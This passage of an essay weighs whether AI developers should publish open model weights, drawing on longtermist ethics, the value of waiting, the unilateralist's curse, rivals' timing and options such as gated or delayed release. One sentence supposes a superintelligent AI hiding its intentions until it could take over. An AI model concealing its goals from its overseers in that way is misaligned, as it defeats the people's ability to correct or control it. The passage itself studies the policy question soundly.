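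A developer in this position can still look for choices that seem good on most estimates, such as paying to fix software flaws or removing virology from the training data. Greaves and MacAskill add that someone who cannot tell which action would help can fund research on the question or save resources until the answer is clearer. For a developer, that would mean withholding the weights while paying people to study them.

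### Very small probabilities

Suppose someone must choose between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but almost certainly saves nobody. Greaves and MacAskill, who give this example, accept that saving the thousand seems at least permissible. If it is, a tiny chance of affecting an enormous future may not outweigh large and likely benefits today.

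Greaves and MacAskill reply that the alternatives also have strange results. Suppose someone is offered a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but with a far larger prize. If they refuse to follow the series to its end, they must stop somewhere, and at that point even an arbitrarily large prize would not make up for a tiny drop in probability. Greaves and MacAskill also think the probabilities are often not so small. People wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, when the risk of dying is about one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that by spending $1 billion well, society could avert an AI catastrophe with a probability of at least one in 100,000. They are less sure about a single donor, whose gift might change the risk by only one in ten billion.

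A near-frontier developer is probably closer to society's position than to the donor's, because so few organisations can make the same choice. But an invented probability multiplied by 10²⁴ can support either side. A longtermist case for or against a release is therefore worth acting on only if it explains how the release would lead to the outcome and gives some evidence for each step.

### The value of waiting

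Economists have a more practical argument for caution before an irreversible act. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied it to developing natural land of uncertain future value. An owner can leave a wilderness alone, learn more, and still build on it later, but cannot restore it after building. Leaving the land alone therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD gives three conditions for it: an uncertain outcome, an irreversible act, and an opportunity to learn more.

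Suppose a safe model would bring benefits of 10 in each of two periods, while a dangerous one would cause a loss of 100. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and the developer will learn whether it is by the end of the first period. These figures are illustrative.

| Choice | If the model is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
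| Wait, then release if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now is better than never releasing, but waiting is better still. By waiting, the developer gives up one period's benefit but avoids the loss. Waiting becomes the better choice when the chance of danger exceeds about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, releasing now would do more good than harm on average, but it would still be a mistake because waiting would do better. A longtermist would put the loss far higher than 100. If it were 10,000, the threshold for waiting would fall to about 0.1%.

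The developer gains from waiting only if it learns something. Suppose there is only an 80% chance that its tests will settle the question. If they don't, it should keep the model private, because with one period left, release would lose 1 on average. Waiting is then worth 7.2, which is less than releasing now. This argument therefore doesn't justify holding back weights without studying them.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is only partly true of model weights, because a developer can test a model privately but may discover some dangers only after many outsiders have used it.

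In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues for patience with open releases because he thinks governments rarely act on warnings but react strongly after a first, small disaster. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he would wait for an early incident rather than spend political effort on a ban now. He makes an exception for AI takeover, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

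This approach is reasonable for a series of models that improve gradually. It is riskier for any single release, because a government can respond to the first incident by banning the next model but cannot recall the one that caused it. Alexander also acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempted attack between the mild stage and the deadly one.

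Waiting can also do permanent harm. If delaying by one period in the example carried a 1% chance of a lock-in with a loss of 100, waiting would be worth 8, the same as releasing now. Any higher chance would favour release. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports withholding only to the extent that withholding preserves future options.

Ord thinks humanity as a whole can be patient. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay permanently shrinks what humanity could ever reach by about one part in five billion. By that measure, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than one in five billion. But the measure includes only lost resources, not the people whom a useful model could have helped that year or any lead that a small group might gain.

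### When one optimist is enough

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin introduced a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same and had not, but one was enough, and the rabbits ruined large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate a general problem. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic member in effect decides, so the group acts too often, even if every member cares only about the common good.

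Suppose N developers each have the same dangerous model, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With an illustrative p of 20%, the chance is 36% for two developers and 67% for five.

The opposite mistake becomes common when any one member can block an action, as any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can. Suppose five reviewers each have a 20% chance of misjudging a model, whether it is safe or dangerous, and their errors are again independent.

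| Reviewers who must favour release | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of withholding a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 67% | 0.03% |
| At least three | 6% | 6% |
| At least four | 0.7% | 26% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

A majority vote makes it fairly rare to release a dangerous model or withhold a safe one. Someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe might prefer to require four votes to release, because the reviewers can reconsider a safe model later if they withhold it.

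Correlated errors change these figures. If all five reviewers rely on the same flawed test, they will all make the same mistake, and the chance of either error will be 20% under every voting rule. In that case, neither adding developers nor holding a vote changes the risk. Real developers' errors are partly correlated, since they share many benchmarks but also run their own tests. A vote therefore helps most when the reviewers test the model in different ways and form their own views before comparing results.

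Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where scientists agreed on guidelines. Developers could do something similar for a dangerous capability, but they would have to include developers in other countries, because if each country applied only its own law, the most permissive government would decide for everyone.

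Developers who cannot coordinate can each become more cautious. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, errors in judging an action are as large as the usual variation in how good such actions are. Each developer should then act only if its estimate of the action's value is above zero by 0.54 standard deviations when there are two developers, or by 1 standard deviation when there are four. In practice, a developer can ask whether it would still think a release was wise if it learned that every other developer with a similar model had decided not to release theirs.

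Other developers' restraint is good evidence that release is dangerous only if they held back because they judged it dangerous, and closed developers have a commercial reason to keep their weights private anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that developers can also have an incentive to release, because they can gain customers and influence while other people are harmed by misuse.

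Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought nobody should. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the imagined vote could include people who were not able to act themselves, and many of these outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further than the objection and defends unilateral action in general.

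The choice of voters matters for AI too. A vote among near-frontier developers would leave out everyone who thought it unwise to build such models, as well as the billions of people a release could affect. The Alignment Forum essay calls releasing a model that might help amateurs make bioweapons "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, has made the decision.

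### How rivals change the effect of a release

More developers make a mistaken release more likely, but they also reduce the difference that any one of them makes. Suppose a model would be useful for 60 months. A rival will release an equal one after 4 months with probability r, and otherwise never. By releasing its own model now, a developer adds an expected

4r + 60(1 − r)

months in which people have such a model. If r is 0.9, it adds 9.6 months. If r is 0.3, it adds 43.2. These figures are illustrative too.

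The good and the harm a developer is responsible for both grow with the number of months before a rival would have published a similar model. When rivals are unlikely to publish, the net effect of people using the model is four and a half times as large, whether it is good or harmful. A shortage of independent developers is therefore not a reason to release a model whose dangers outweigh its benefits.

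However, the harm may not be spread evenly over time. Suppose a model can exploit certain software flaws, and companies with early access to it need four months to fix them. Releasing it now causes up to four months of harm whatever the rival does, but the benefit is still 9.6 or 43.2 months. In that case, scarcity strengthens the case for releasing now, although the developer could avoid most of the harm by waiting four months to release the model. If the model could help someone make a pandemic virus, and defences would take many years, scarcity would increase the harm as much as the benefit.

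Rivals may also respond to what a developer does. For example, DeepSeek's policy sets easier conditions for models weaker than the strongest open-weight one, so another company's release can make those conditions apply to DeepSeek's next model. If withholding a model reduced the chance of a rival's release from 90% to 50%, releasing it would add 32 months instead of 9.6.

The effect also differs from one group of users to another, which is the main concern of Commey's model. Each group that lacks the weights eventually finds a substitute, perhaps by stealing a model or using a foreign one. If it does so at a rate of λ per year, a release raises its chance of having the ability after t years by

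e^(−λt).

Under Commey's illustrative rates, releasing a model raises sophisticated attackers' chance of having the ability after one year by 39 percentage points. It raises ordinary defenders' chance by 50 points, because they have fewer ways to find a substitute. Unskilled criminals may have almost no way to find one, so their chance could rise by nearly 100 points. Withholding a model may therefore hold back defenders more than expert attackers, but it may also keep the ability from the people least able to get it elsewhere.

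Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31%, permanent controlled access in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, release with safeguards and controlled access nearly tied, at 33% and 32%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that each policy is right. The severity of a catastrophe is also one of the assumptions, so people who disagree about how much the far future matters cannot use the model to resolve their disagreement.

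### Whether "others will do it anyway" is an excuse

A developer that defends a release by saying others will soon publish something similar is making a forecast and needs evidence for it. The developer should name a rival that is likely to publish an equal model and say when. In the example above, even a 90% chance that a rival will do so leaves the developer responsible for almost ten extra months of availability.

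If a company excuses its release by saying it will do little harm because rivals exist, it cannot consistently claim a duty to release based on a shortage of other developers.

When several developers use the excuse, each helps make it true for the others. Greaves and MacAskill say people can have a duty to vote or to reduce their carbon footprint, even though each person's effect on any other individual is tiny. By the same reasoning, a small contribution to a large harm can still be wrong.

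People judge what someone does as well as the difference it makes. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells poison to a murderer is still to blame even if the shop next door would have sold it. The comparison is unfair to most developers, whose users are mostly harmless, but it becomes fairer as evidence of grave misuse grows.

The excuse is stronger when a particular danger already exists. Commey considers a hostile government that already has an equivalent model. Withholding another one would not reduce what that government can do, and might deny defenders a useful tool. The developer would still need to consider unskilled criminals, who have no such model.

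A lone supplier cannot use the excuse, and it bears more responsibility for both the benefits it withholds and the harm it makes possible. It also has more control, because no other developer can release an equal model by mistake and waiting keeps the decision open. A developer whose rival will probably publish in four months gains much less by waiting for a year. The lone supplier therefore has the strongest reason to test a model thoroughly before release, and to publish it if the tests go well.

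Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose a near-best option, as long as it requires no serious wrong and only a fairly minor personal sacrifice. On this principle, a lone supplier might have to give up some profit to make a valuable and safe model public. The principle does not extend to endangering strangers. They deny that a better far future would justify atrocities, partly because another option would almost always do a similar amount of good.

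That answer is a problem for anyone who would accept 100,000 deaths a year for the sake of safety research. The developer would be imposing a grave risk on people who never agreed to it, so it should first find out whether researchers could do the same work with private access. This holds even though publishing a model is not an atrocity and societies permit many products that sometimes kill people.

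### Other ways to meet the duty

If developers have a duty, it is to help ensure the public has capable models that no single company controls. A developer could do this without immediately publishing the weights of its best model.

The developer could fund others, such as universities or a public consortium. Paying them to publish equally dangerous weights would not avoid the problem, since the same people would gain the same abilities. Each new organisation able to release a dangerous model also makes a mistaken release more likely. In the earlier example, adding a sixth developer raises the chance from 67% to 74%. A funder could reduce this danger by requiring shared safety testing.

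The developer could offer gated access. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that in future some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. Commey proposes that operators of critical infrastructure keep a vetted model, which the developer need not publish, on their own machines. Independent institutions in several countries could also hold copies as a modest check on the developer's power, but the public would have to trust those institutions.

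The developer could also delay releasing the weights. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a selected defender puts protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With Commey's illustrative rates, the chance is about 9% for a two-week delay and 55% for a five-month delay. With these rates, it never exceeds 72%, however long the delay, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

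Commey wants to tie the release to results such as tested patches. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a process of fixed length, because red tape and special interests could otherwise prolong it. A developer could combine the two by announcing a release date and letting an independent body postpone it only for a specific, unresolved danger. To make the promise credible, the developer could give that body a copy of the weights to publish on that date. The body would need security as good as the developer's, since anyone who stole its copy could publish the weights early.
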